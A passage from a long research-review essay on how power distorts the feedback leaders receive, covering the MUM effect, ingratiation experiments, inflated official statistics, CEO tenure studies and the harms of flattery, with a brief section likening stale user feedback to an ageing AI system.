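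Cockpits are unusually favourable to honesty, which is a more serious limit on the case. The first officer and the captain share the consequences of a mistake, the truth usually emerges within minutes, and instruments and recorders show what it was. Everyone has the same training, and a regulator can enforce the procedures. CRM was designed for people who want the captain to succeed but find it hard to correct him. Saddam's generals knew how to phrase bad news, and a course in assertiveness would not have protected them. The ASRS is a closer model for settings where people stay silent because honesty could harm them, since it reduces that risk. Whether similar conditions exist for the people who judge AI systems is a separate question.

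## Do subordinates hide bad news from rulers and managers?

The Portland captain who ran out of fuel and the generals who lied to Saddam Hussein are memorable because disaster followed. People rarely write up the many meetings at which a leader hears bad news and deals with it. Showing that power corrupts feedback therefore requires evidence that subordinates regularly withhold bad news, and that they withhold more of it from people who have power over them. Psychologists and economists have looked for both in laboratories and workplaces. They can't run experiments on dictators, but they can sometimes check officials' reports against satellite images, electricity use or readings from automatic instruments.

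### Keeping quiet about bad news

*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes a 1970 experiment by the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser. While each of 36 participants was busy with a task, an experimenter came in and announced that another participant, who was absent, should call home for some news. For some the news was good and for others it was bad. The experimenters left, and an actor playing the absent participant arrived. Almost everyone mentioned the message. When the news was good, 82% also told the actor it was good, but when it was bad, only 26% told the actor it was bad, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything more. This is called the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages.

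In a 1972 follow-up, Tesser, Rosen and a colleague gave participants a message for one of two people who were out of the room, then sent only one of the two back. When the person returning was a bystander, 85% of participants said that the other person's call had come and whether the news was good or bad. When it was the person concerned, all of them passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. Similarly, a leader may not be told that a project is failing even though others are discussing it.

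People's reluctance to share bad news is moderate and fairly reliable. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, puts the typical correlation between bad news and reluctance at 0.3 to 0.4. He tested the effect again with 165 pairs of women, in which one woman marked the other's test and had to tell her the score, which he had secretly fixed at 30% or 85%. Those with a low score to report took longer to speak, whether the other woman was a close friend or a stranger. O'Neal, Levine and Frank (1979), in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, found some evidence outside the laboratory by "losing" postcards on public transport in five European cities. People returned more of the cards with good news, though only if the message was important, and not in Madrid.

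People may keep quiet to spare the other person's feelings or to protect themselves. In an experiment by Bond and Anderson, which Dibble recounts, people who had to report a failing test score hesitated longest when the test-taker could see them. This suggests self-protection, since concern for the test-taker's feelings should have slowed them equally when they were unseen. Dibble's own results in *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013) also fit self-protection better. Messengers have reason to worry about themselves. In eleven experiments summarized by the British Psychological Society, Leslie John and colleagues at Harvard found that people dislike those who bring them bad news, even when the messenger clearly had no control over it.

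None of this evidence involves power. The most direct test of dependence is in *A Self-Presentational Approach to Transmission of Good and Bad News*, in which 275 students imagined having news for someone. Those who depended on the recipient were more likely to pass on good news and less likely to pass on bad news than those who didn't. A second study with 74 people did not find this interaction, but it was much smaller and could easily have missed a real effect. The evidence that dependence worsens the MUM effect is therefore weaker than the evidence for the effect itself.

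The reluctance also weakens, or at least changes form, when passing on news is somebody's job. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers who had to tell supervisors whether their budget requests had succeeded. The students chose to deliver bad news face to face more often than by memo or telephone, although the researchers had expected them to avoid doing so by using memos. The news went down the hierarchy, where the messenger has less to fear, but the result resembles the airlines' experience with required callouts.

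### What employees keep from their bosses

The classic study of how news travels up a hierarchy is William Read's *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962). Read asked 52 pairs of managers and their direct superiors in three large American companies to rank the problems the junior manager faced. He took a larger difference between the two rankings to mean that the superior knew less. Superiors tended to know less when the junior manager was more eager for promotion (a correlation of about −0.4 between ambition and accuracy), but this link was weaker when the junior manager trusted the superior. In *Failures in Upward Communication in Organizations* (1974), Karlene Roberts and Charles O'Reilly followed up with questionnaires in several organizations and found that trust in the superior mattered most.

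Ambition seems to affect whether subordinates filter bad news, but not reliably. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, call the evidence on who filters inconsistent. They interviewed 40 full-time workers who took management classes in the evening or at weekends. Of these, 34 (85%) recalled at least one important issue they had felt unable to raise with a boss. About half were generally comfortable speaking up, and 23% said outright that they were not.

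The 85% is easy to over-read because one silence in an average of four years in a job was enough to count, and the interviewees had volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors. The topics they kept quiet about are more informative. The most common was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, mentioned by 37.5%, while 35% mentioned problems in how the organization worked or ideas for improving it. A manager would struggle to learn these things from a spreadsheet. People mostly feared being labelled a complainer or troublemaker and damaging relationships they needed. One man, told to shut up when he raised a concern, said he couldn't risk his job and had become a "yes man".

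In an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, cited in NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found in an experiment and two surveys, also reported by NYU Stern, that people who feel they have little power at work are more likely to stay silent.

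Companies often put a senior executive in charge of a major project to give it weight. According to Carrier Management (2014), a trade magazine for insurers, research on project reports suggests that the more powerful the leader seems, the less inclined subordinates are to report accurately. The same research found that executives often ignored the bad news that employees did bring them.

### An experiment with a boss who sets the pay

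Surveys rely on people's own accounts of their silence, but *Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012) directly measured how much people shift their opinions towards their boss's. The 500 participants, who were French students, first rated a painting, a piece of reggae, a carbon tax and a proposal to regularize illegal immigrants on a scale from 1 to 100. The computer then put them in groups of one manager and three workers, and each worker answered two quiz questions. The manager, who earned a fixed wage, gave ten points to one worker and five to each of the other two, and could look at the workers' scores and opinions before deciding.

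In one version, the workers learned the manager's opinion and could change their own before the manager saw it. When the two opinions differed, workers moved closer to the manager's 56.6% of the time. Some people like to agree, so in another version the computer awarded the high pay at random, and workers moved closer 31.6% of the time. The difference of 25 percentage points looks like an attempt to win favour. Workers who had done badly in the quiz closed slightly more of the gap between their opinion and the manager's, and those who felt strongly about their opinion closed less of it.

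When workers could not change their opinions, having the opinion closest to the manager's raised a worker's chance of getting the ten points by about 22 percentage points, compared with 32 for having the best score. When managers knew that workers could change their opinions, they gave agreement less weight, and its effect fell to about 10 percentage points. They still rewarded it, although they had good reason to suspect it. Of the 71 managers whom Robin and colleagues could classify, 34 rewarded agreement, and ten of those ignored the scores altogether.

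Robin and colleagues then tried three remedies:

- Charging workers one point to change their opinion cut the share who did so from about 63% to 36%.
- Tying the manager's pay to the workers' scores made managers care more about performance, but workers shifted their opinions as often as before.
- Using a longer quiz with the same questions for everyone, so that scores meant more, also left the workers' behaviour unchanged.

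The fee should perhaps have worked even better. The high prize was worth five extra points, so a 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of getting it was worth about half a point, or half the fee. Many workers must have overestimated how much their manager wanted agreement, which suggests that a boss can have yes-men without rewarding them much.

Opinions on reggae have no right answer, so these managers lost no information about the world. The stakes were also only a few euros, and the computer reshuffled the groups at random every round, so workers had no lasting boss to please. The experiment shows that people adjust what they tell a boss to suit what they think the boss wants, and it measures how much they do so. Whether this leaves a leader badly informed depends on what other information the leader has.

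### Harvest reports and growth figures

The most lethal known case of inflated reporting is the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that China's Communist Party began in 1958 to collectivize farming and industrialize rapidly. Local officials competed to announce record harvests. The government first put the 1958 grain harvest at 375 million tonnes and later cut the figure to about 200 million. Meanwhile, it bought grain from the countryside based on the higher numbers. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from about 16 million to 45 million.

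James Kung and Shuo Chen's *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011) tests whether officials' career incentives contributed to China's Great Leap famine. It compares provinces whose leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee with those whose leaders were only alternate members. Alternates could hope for promotion to full membership, which brought much more status and power, while full members had little chance of rising further. Provinces under alternates had an excess procurement ratio about 3% higher and about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people. By Kung and Chen's estimate, the leader's rank alone accounted for about 17% of the excess death rate.

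Their data cover how much grain officials took but not what the officials reported, so some of the gap could be due to zeal rather than lying. The famine also had causes that had little to do with dishonesty. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared show in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015) that more people died in regions that grew more food per head. They trace this to a system that set each region's quota from past harvests and couldn't adjust when a harvest failed. Such a system would have taken too much grain even if officials had reported honestly.

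Mao Zedong knew that officials were exaggerating yields. In April 1959 he wrote to officials down to the level of village production teams, telling them to report yields truthfully. In July his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent him a private letter criticizing the campaign. Mao circulated the letter, had Peng dismissed and began a purge of people with similar views. After that, officials had a clear reason to keep exaggerating despite the April letter. The 1959 harvest was smaller than the previous one, but the state took a larger share of it.

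For recent decades, satellite records of light at night provide an outside check on reported economic growth. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez found that autocracies report more growth than democracies for the same increase in light. He estimates that the most autocratic governments overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so they would report true growth of 2% as 2.7%. The pattern is stronger where governments have more reason to exaggerate, and he found that differences in economic structure did not explain it.

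But these are published figures, and a ruler may order the exaggeration himself and keep the true numbers secret. Studies within one country come closer to showing what rulers are told. China's central government judges provincial leaders partly on growth. Jeremy Wallace's *Juking the Stats?* (2016) compared the growth that provinces reported with the growth in their electricity use, which attracts less attention. The gap widened in years when a province's leadership changed and good numbers were most useful to an official's career.

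### Iraq and Russia

The Iraqi case from 2003 is stronger than most because the Americans captured the units' optimistic readiness reports. Only the evidence about the motives behind them comes from the generals' later accounts.

Many people have explained why Vladimir Putin's advisers would have misled him over the decision to invade Ukraine in February 2022, but few documents show that they did. On 30 March 2022 Kate Bedingfield, the White House communications director, said that Putin's senior advisers were "too afraid to tell him the truth" about the war and the economy. She cited declassified intelligence but published none of it, and the Kremlin denied the claim. The US government was also arming Ukraine at the time, so it was not a neutral source.

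On 21 February 2022, three days before Russia invaded Ukraine, Putin asked each official at a televised Security Council meeting whether to recognize two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, stammered, and Putin told him to speak plainly. Naryshkin then said he supported making the regions part of Russia, and Putin corrected him, saying the question was whether to recognize their independence. The exchange shows Naryshkin trying to guess the answer Putin wanted, but it doesn't show what he had told Putin in private.

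Accurate information also seems to have been available. In early February Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel who had worked on the Russian general staff, warned in a Moscow military newspaper that Ukrainians would fight and that the war would not be quick. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2022 that a polling firm with ties to the FSB, Russia's security service, had found before the war that most Ukrainians would see Russian troops as occupiers. The public evidence does not show whether somebody kept such findings from Putin or he saw them and did not believe them.

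### How rulers buy information

Many rulers spend heavily on getting around this problem. Saddam ran several security services that watched the army and one another. Chinese emperors sent out censors to inspect provincial officials, and the Communist Party sends inspection teams today. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then the party chief of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told the American ambassador that regional growth figures were "man-made". According to a diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks published, he looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans instead.

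A ruler can also use a freer press to check on his officials. In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin model a dictator who needs honest news to see whether his officials are doing their jobs, but the same news helps citizens organize against him. A dictator with plenty of oil can tolerate a bad bureaucracy, so he prefers to restrict the media, while one without oil needs a working economy and tolerates more criticism. Their data from many countries fit the model: media freedom was lower where oil reserves were larger, especially in non-democracies.

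Peter Lorentzen applies similar reasoning to China. In *Regularizing Rioting* (2013), he argues that the government tolerates small protests over wages or land because they reveal which groups are angry and which local officials are corrupt. In *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014), he argues that the government lets journalists investigate lower officials when the country is calm and restricts them when tension rises. The government therefore loses this source of information when bad news is most serious.

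Communist governments invited citizens to write in with complaints. Martin Dimitrov, who studied the archives of communist Bulgaria, found that its leaders read the volume of letters as a measure of trust, since people complain to a government they expect to act. A fall in complaints could therefore look like good news when it meant that people had lost trust, and complaints did fall in the regime's last years.

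A ruler can dismiss accurate warnings even when they reach him. In March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, sent Stalin a report that listed accurate signs of a coming German attack but concluded that most of them were probably disinformation. Golikov's predecessor had contradicted Stalin and lost his job, as David Murphy recounts in *What Stalin Knew* (2005). Five days before the invasion, the security minister forwarded Stalin a warning from an agent in the German air ministry. Stalin wrote an obscenity on it and called the agent a "disinformer". He dismissed the German threat both times, although only Golikov's report had played down the evidence.

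### How much filtering remains

Countermeasures reduce the distortion but can leave some of it in place. China's statistics bureau knows that provinces exaggerate, so it marks their figures down before it publishes the national total. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) found that these corrections averaged about 5% of GDP from the mid-2000s. After 2008 the provinces exaggerated more, but the corrections did not grow to match. Tax records, which are harder to fake, implied that official national growth was then nearly two percentage points a year too high.

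Subordinates can filter out complaints before they reach senior officials, even when citizens make them in public. *Concealing Corruption* (2018), by Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen, examines internal reports from a Chinese agency that monitors online grievances for senior officials. The agency tended to leave out accusations of corruption against lower officials or people connected to them by patronage. It seldom invented anything, so a superior who checked each line of a report against the original posts would usually have found it accurate.

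The largest measured gap between what officials reported and the truth concerns air pollution in China. City officials used to collect the readings themselves, and their careers depended partly on the results. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and colleagues, 2022) examines what happened when automatic monitors began sending readings straight to the central government. On the day a city switched over, the reported concentration of coarse particles rose by 35% on average, and it stayed higher. The air had not changed overnight, so the old readings had hidden about a quarter of the pollution.

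Taking people out of the reporting chain removed most, but not all, of their opportunities to alter the numbers. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an entered monitoring stations and stuffed cotton gauze into the air samplers. A court later sent several of them to prison.

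## Do leaders learn less the longer they stay?

Leaders usually gain power as they stay in office. If power degrades feedback, a chief executive should hear less of the truth in his fifteenth year than in his fifth, and respond less to what he hears. But he has also had ten more years to learn the job, so his decisions may not get worse even if his information does. Researchers have looked for signs of decline in company results, records of whom executives consult, and experiments on how people use advice.

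### The seasons of a chief executive's tenure

Management scholars Donald Hambrick and Gregory Fukutomi set out the theory behind most of this work in *The seasons of a CEO's tenure* (1991). They divided a chief executive's time in office into five seasons. Chief executives first do what the board hired them to do, then experiment, then settle on an approach. In the fourth season, convergence, they make mostly small changes that reinforce this approach. In the fifth, dysfunction, they carry on out of habit while the firm suffers.

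Five things change over a leader's tenure. One is his commitment to a *paradigm*, meaning his picture of how the business works and the methods he knows how to use.

| | Early years | Middle years | Late years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to a paradigm | Moderate, sometimes loosened by experiments | Strong | Very strong |
| Knowledge of the job | Low but rising fast | High | High, hardly rising |
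| Sources of information | Many, little filtered | Fewer, more filtered | Very few, heavily filtered |
| Interest in the job | High | Fairly high | Falling |
| Power | Low | Growing | Very strong |

Knowledge grows fastest at the start, and the harmful changes build up later, so the theory predicts that performance rises and then falls. *Performance over the CEO Lifecycle* puts the turning point at about six years. Hambrick and Fukutomi proposed this pattern but did not test it, and they combined several causes that could each produce the fall:

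- The leader's sources narrow, so less of the truth reaches him.
- The leader stops listening to reports that still arrive.
- The environment moves on, so what he correctly learned years ago is no longer true.

A leader can become worse informed in a changing environment even if everyone is honest and he listens to them all. Suppose a leader estimates what customers will pay from one honest report a year. Each report has an error variance of 4, and he weights all his past reports equally. His estimate keeps improving if the true figure never changes, but if the figure rises by half a unit a year, the old reports pull his estimate down.

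| Reports received | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error, figure never changes | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average squared error, figure rises by half a unit a year | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 |

If the figure rose by three units a year, his estimate would be worse in the second year than in the first.

### Company results

Henderson, Miller and Hambrick (2006), in *How quickly do CEOs become obsolete?*, found a similar contrast between 98 chief executives of branded food companies, a fairly stable business, and 228 in the fast-changing computer industry. Food companies' performance improved steadily with the chief executive's tenure and declined only under the few who served more than 10 to 15 years. Computer companies did best when their chief executives started, and their performance fell steadily after that. Henderson and colleagues think the computer executives'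 paradigms went out of date faster than they could learn.

In *Stale in the Saddle* (1991), Danny Miller found that firms with long-serving chief executives had strategies and structures less suited to their surroundings, especially in uncertain settings and where a few owners held much of the company. Firms with a worse match also had worse financial results.

These findings fit the explanation that the environment changes around the leader, but they don't rule out the other two. A leader who has stopped listening, or who no longer gets information from others, also does little harm while conditions stay the same. All three explanations therefore predict a larger decline in the computer industry than in the food industry.

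Luo, Kanuri and Andrews (2014), in *How does CEO tenure matter?*, followed 365 American companies from 2000 to 2010. According to Temple University (2014), where two of the three researchers worked, the longer a chief executive served, the stronger the firm's relationship with its employees became, while its relationship with customers eventually weakened. The average tenure was 7.6 years, and the researchers estimated the best length at 4.8 years.

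Their explanation is that long-serving chief executives rely more on people inside the firm and less on outside information about markets and customers. Roberto (2018) quotes Andrews as saying that such a leader ends up surrounded by "a lot of 'yes' people". But the data describe the firm's relationships, not what the chief executive heard, so the claim about yes-men is an interpretation. A strong relationship with employees could even mean that they speak more freely.

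Newer work puts the turning point much later. *CEO Tenure and Firm Value*, which François Brochet and colleagues summarized for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, measures how a company's value changes during its leader's tenure. Roberto (2023) reports that value rose for the first 14 years among the American companies in the S&P 1500. The estimates of 4.8 and 14 years come from different measures and samples, and the gap suggests that leaders don't go stale after a fixed number of years.

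### Survivors, founders and ageing firms

Company results can also mislead because boards don't keep every chief executive. Allgood and Farrell (2003) note in *The Match between CEO and Firm* that a substantial share of departures come in the first few years. Chief executives who are still there after ten years are therefore not a fair sample of those who started.

Dismissing weaker chief executives can hide a real decline in those who stay. Suppose half of new chief executives perform at 6 on some scale and half at 4, and each year boards dismiss a fifth of the remaining weaker ones. The average starts at 5. After five years only a third of the weaker group remain, so the average is 5.5 even though nobody has improved. If every chief executive had also lost 0.1 points a year, the average would still be 5.0, and a researcher who compared leaders by tenure would see no decline.

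Founders also complicate comparisons between long- and short-serving leaders, because they tend to stay longer than hired managers, often own much of the company, and may have skills or a commitment that hired managers lack. Following the same person over time removes such fixed differences, but each year in office also adds a year to the age of the leader and of the firm, and a firm may slow down as it matures whoever runs it. Researchers can't separate these effects within one person's record, so they have to compare firms that changed leaders at different ages.

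Leaders also benefit from experience, and tenure measures those benefits together with everything else that comes with time in the job. The review *CEO tenure* notes that researchers have used tenure as a proxy for a chief executive's skill, rigidity and power. Finding no link between tenure and an outcome could mean that none of these matters or that their effects cancel out.

### Whom executives ask for advice

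Records of advice bear more directly on the question because they show what leaders seek out. McDonald and Westphal (2003), in *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends*, surveyed the heads of 600 large American companies in January 1999 and obtained usable data on 241. The chief executives listed the managers at other firms they had asked for advice on strategy in the past year, how often they had asked, and whether each adviser was a friend. The researchers also wrote to the advisers, whose accounts closely matched the chief executives'.

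The average chief executive had sought such advice about nine times, and 74% of those conversations were with friends. Chief executives turned more to friends when their company was doing badly compared with its industry. The estimates imply that a fall of one standard deviation in market-to-book value, the ratio of a company's stock market value to its value in the accounts, was associated with about 11% more advice from friends and 10% less from other people. It was also associated with about 31% more advice from people in the same industry and 19% less from people in other industries.

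When chief executives consulted friends more, their companies changed their mix of products and countries less over the next two years. If results had already been poor, the companies were also worth less three or four years later. McDonald and Westphal think friends reassured the chief executives that their strategy was right. They checked that poor results came before the change in advice, but a chief executive who had already decided not to change course might also turn to friends. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Confirming behaviour* (2020) describes a similar pattern inside firms, where the heads of struggling companies consulted colleagues who were less likely to offer fresh insight.

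McDonald and Westphal included tenure only as a control, but the result bears directly on the seasons theory. Longer-serving chief executives sought less advice of all six kinds measured, and the difference was statistically significant for four. Of two chief executives with the same earlier advice-seeking habits, the one with ten more years in office would have sought about 20% less advice from friends and 13% less from others. Long-serving leaders therefore sought less advice overall rather than replacing critics with friends. They may have needed less help, but the survey can't show whether they did.

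Power did not have the expected effect either. A chief executive who also chairs the board usually has more power than one who answers to a separate chairman. In the 1999 survey, those with a separate chairman sought about 39% more advice from friends. *Getting Them To Think Outside The Circle* (McDonald, Khanna and Westphal, 2008) later reported a more conventional result, that the forms of oversight and pay economists recommend led chief executives to consult people whose views were more likely to differ from their own. The evidence on whether power makes a leader seek out agreement is therefore mixed.

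None of these advisers depended on the person they advised. Leaders also influence which subordinates and directors stay around them, and power does seem to matter here. In *Protecting Your Friends*, Hadlock, Huang and colleagues found that division managers connected to the chief executive were much less likely to leave the firm and much more likely to be promoted. Their departures were unrelated to their division's performance, and the protection appeared stronger where oversight of the firm was weaker. In *External Networking*, Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate found that firms with more powerful chief executives were more likely to appoint directors who already had ties to the chief executive. This is some evidence for Wentworth's idea that leaders gradually collect people who agree with them, although managers with ties to the boss may still disagree.

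### Teams that grew isolated without a boss to please

Engineers have long suspected that a stable team comes to think it has nothing to learn from outsiders, an attitude they call the "Not Invented Here" syndrome. *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (Katz and Allen, 1980) tested this on 345 professionals in 50 project teams at one American company's research site. For 15 weeks, everyone listed the people they had talked to about work on one randomly chosen day each week. Managers rated the projects they knew from 1 to 7.

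| Average time members had spent on the team | Average rating (10 teams in each group) |
|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 4.29 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 4.89 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 4.87 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 4.82 |
| 5 years or more | 4.07 |

Katz and Allen fitted a curve to smoothed versions of these figures. With *X* as the average number of years on the team, the expected rating is

4.89 × *X*^0.27 × *e*^(−0.10*X*)

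The middle term represents what members gain by learning to work together, and the last represents steady decay. The rating peaks at about 4.9 after 0.27 / 0.10 = 2.7 years and falls to about 3.9 by year eight.

Teams that had been together longer talked less to professionals outside the company. They also talked less among themselves, though Katz and Allen had expected them to talk more. Different contacts seemed to matter for different work. Among the 12 product development teams, the link between long tenure and poor ratings halved after Katz and Allen adjusted for contact with departments such as marketing and manufacturing, but 12 teams are too few for this to be more than a hint.

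The decline was linked to time on the team rather than age. Once Katz and Allen allowed for time on the team, older engineers did hardly any worse than younger ones, and people with long careers at the company did slightly better if anything. Individual engineers did not talk less as their time in the job grew. The drop in communication appeared only when the researchers grouped engineers by team, and Katz reported the same pattern in a later paper.

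The teams had no power over the outside experts they stopped talking to, so a group's sources of information can narrow without fear or flattery. The narrowing may come from habit, specialization and growing confidence in familiar methods. Alternatively, managers might move the best engineers off old projects, or a difficult project might drag on and keep its team together. Katz and Allen observed each team for only a few months, so they could not watch any of them decline.

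### Whether powerful people listen

Leaders can ignore accurate feedback even when it reaches them. Psychologists test this by asking people to estimate something, showing them another person's estimate, and letting them revise their own. The size of the revision shows how much weight they gave the advice. Because the experimenters control the advice, they can rule out filtering by subordinates.

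*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies. In one, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their co-workers rated how readily they took advice. The other studies included tasks like those described above. People with more power took less advice, and greater confidence in their own judgment explained the link, while mood and the ability to see another person's point of view did not. In the fourth study, the powerful participants were also less accurate.

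In a related set of experiments published in 2012, Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick found that people who felt little power gave an expert's advice more weight than a novice's, but those who felt powerful discounted both. Discounting even expert advice is harder to defend as good judgment than a general preference for one's own opinion. The difference shrank when the experimenters encouraged the powerful participants to see their advisers as partners.

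The yes-man model can illustrate how much a leader loses by giving advice too little weight. An honest report halved the boss's error variance, from 4 to 2, because he gave it the same weight as his own estimate. If he gave it a weight of only 0.2, the variance would be 2.72, and he would lose a little over a third of the benefit. When the report was shaded towards his opinion, even a shrewd boss lost four-fifths of the benefit. In this example, a leader does better giving honest reports too little weight than carefully interpreting reports from yes-men.

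Neither the experiments nor the survey of professionals shows that leaders listen less the longer they stay. Participants in the experiments felt powerful for only minutes, and the survey compared people at one point in time. Long-serving leaders might grow more confident because they feel powerful or because they have often been right, and only the first kind of confidence would be a mistake.

### Political leaders

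Comparable research on politicians mostly measures results. Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden, in *The Dictator Effect* (2015), found that economic growth was lower, inflation higher and institutions weaker the longer a dictator had ruled. This could be because rulers lose touch, but also because they take more for themselves and their allies over the years, or stay in power by means that damage the economy. Saddam Hussein, who went from visiting army units to reading their reports, is only one example of a leader whose sources narrowed.

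*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (2011), by James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose, uses differences in American states' term limits to compare governors who had the same eligibility to run again but had served different numbers of terms. Those in a later term did better on measures such as economic growth. Governors may improve with experience, or voters may re-elect the better ones. But few governors serve long enough to reach the seasons in which Hambrick and Fukutomi expect trouble.

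### Telling the three explanations apart

Each kind of evidence isolates a different part of the process. Lists of contacts show that leaders have fewer sources the longer they stay, but not whether they know less as a result. Experiments with fixed advice show that power makes people listen less, but they don't test the effect of time. Sudden changes in an industry come closest to isolating the effect of the environment. *Adapt or Perish* (Guay, Taylor and Xiao, 2014) notes that boards often dismiss chief executives who were successful earlier, and its results suggest that chief executives struggle to adapt to shocks in their industry. Those who succeeded before the shock were probably generally competent, but may have missed or ignored the warnings.

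To separate the causes fully, researchers would need to know which reports reached a leader each year, how accurate they were and what the leader did with them. Captured archives sometimes contain such records, but company studies rarely do. On present evidence, changes in the environment probably explain much of the difference between industries. There is more direct evidence that leaders' sources of information narrow over time than that leaders become less willing to listen.

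### A learner that does not age

An AI system does not get bored, and its developers can decide how strongly it responds to new feedback, so two of the late-season changes need not occur. Its environment can still change, though. A system that gave its users' old corrections the same weight as new ones would behave like the leader with ten years of honest reports, and it would make more and more errors on subjects that change.

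The research teams' isolation depended on how long the group had been together, not on the age of its members. If the same held for an AI system and its regular users, a newly trained model would get the same narrow feedback as its predecessor as long as the same people judged it. The feedback would worsen as the users' average time on the system increased, whatever the age of the model, and it would worsen faster if dissatisfied users left.

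Long-standing users, like experienced leaders, know their system well and may notice faults that a newcomer would miss, so their feedback on stable tasks could keep improving for years. The decline should therefore appear mainly on tasks where the right answer changes quickly. A developer could test this by asking new and long-standing users to judge the same answers on such tasks, then comparing both groups' judgments with those of independent experts. If the long-standing users judged at least as well as the new ones, the comparison with ageing teams would not hold.

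## How flattery does harm: false information, reinforcement or self-image

Suppose a chief executive launches a weak product and her deputies call it a triumph. She may believe them and order too much stock. She may not believe them but still enjoy the praise, and launch similar products because launches bring praise. Or she may conclude that she is unusually talented at business, and trust her own judgment too much when she next hires a finance director.

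The praise changes something different in each case, and each kind of harm should leave its own trace.

| How flattery does harm | What it changes | What should tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| False information | Beliefs about the world | The harm shrinks when the leader has outside data |
| Reinforcement | Tendencies to act | The harm survives knowing that the praise is insincere |
| Self-image | Beliefs about oneself | The harm spreads to decisions that nobody praised |

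Real sales figures would stop the executive from ordering too much stock, but she might still want more applause, and she would learn nothing from them about finance directors. The tests overlap a little, since enough bad figures could also lower her opinion of herself, so a single result is rarely enough to identify the kind of harm.

### What a good report is worth

Leaders who know that people flatter them often assume they can allow for it. A small calculation shows how little this helps. Suppose projects go badly 30% of the time. When a project goes well, the people running it always say so. When it goes badly, they admit it in one case out of ten. Out of 1,000 projects, the leader hears this:

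| | Reported as going well | Reported as going badly |
|---|---|---|
| 700 projects going well | 700 | 0 |
| 300 projects going badly | 270 | 30 |

A leader who believes every report thinks that 3% of the projects are in trouble. A leader who knows how often staff hide trouble can work out that 270 of the 970 good reports are false. For her, a good report lowers the chance that a project is in trouble only from 30% to 27.8%. She knows how many projects are failing, but she can't tell which of the projects with good reports are among them.

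The reports are worth correspondingly little to her. If inspecting a project always finds trouble in time to prevent the loss, their value depends on what inspections cost. When inspections are cheap, she would otherwise inspect every project, and the 30 admissions save her 3% of the cost. When inspections cost too much to be worthwhile, the admissions let her prevent 30 of the 300 losses, or 10%. Honest reports would have saved her all the inspections in the first case and prevented all the losses in the second.

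More candour helps, but a good report is reliable only if the staff are very candid. If they admitted half of the bad cases, the chance of trouble after a good report would still be 17.6%, compared with 4.1% if they admitted nine out of ten.

Outside data work much better than staff reports. Suppose an independent audit catches 80% of failing projects and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that a project is failing is 7.9%. A favorable staff report lowers it only to 7.2%, so the report adds little. Harm from false information therefore shrinks when outside data exist, as it did when automatic monitors replaced city officials' pollution readings in China.

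*Flattery* (Eylon and Heyd, 2008) gives a philosophical account of why such reports lose their value, comparing flattery with bribery. A hundred gold coins are worth the same whether they pay a debt or a bribe, but a compliment given to win favour is counterfeit even if it happens to be true, because the flatterer would also have said it if it were false and useful. In the example, 700 of the 970 good reports are true, but the leader can rely on them no more than on the 270 false ones.

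Rejecting all praise also does harm. Eylon and Heyd note that powerful people sometimes grow so suspicious that they disregard every favourable judgment of themselves, including the honest ones. They also think a careful flatterer who never exaggerates may be impossible to detect. If so, only an over-suspicious person is safe from flattery, and that person gives up much of what is good in friendship.

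Plutarch, a Greek writer of the first and second centuries, was more hopeful. In his essay on how to tell a flatterer from a friend, he suggested pretending to change one's mind and watching whether the companion's opinion changes too. This would catch a yes-man who follows the leader's views, but not the staff in the example, who report success whatever the leader thinks.

### Praise that people see through

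If praise works as a reward, it will reinforce whatever the leader did to earn it, even if she doesn't believe the praise and knows the people giving it want something.

In the 1950s, the psychologist Joel Greenspoon tested whether signs of approval change what people say. He asked people to say any words that came to mind, and murmured "mm-hmm" whenever they said a plural noun. They began to say more plural nouns. Later researchers found the effect mostly in people who had noticed the pattern, so some participants may have been deliberately giving the experimenter what he seemed to want. That weakens the idea that approval shapes people without their knowledge, but approval could still shape a leader's behavior, since she usually knows which of her actions people applaud.

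People also find flattery harder to dismiss when they are its target. Roos Vonk's *The slime effect* (1998) found that people judged someone who was pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates as extremely dislikeable and slimy. Pleasantness towards a superior made observers suspect an ulterior motive. Vonk later studied people who were themselves flattered. In her experiments, described in ISHN's *Flattery may get you somewhere with employees*, students generally liked their admirers whether or not they thought the compliments were true. She concluded that flattery works because it feels good, even to someone who knows it isn't entirely accurate.

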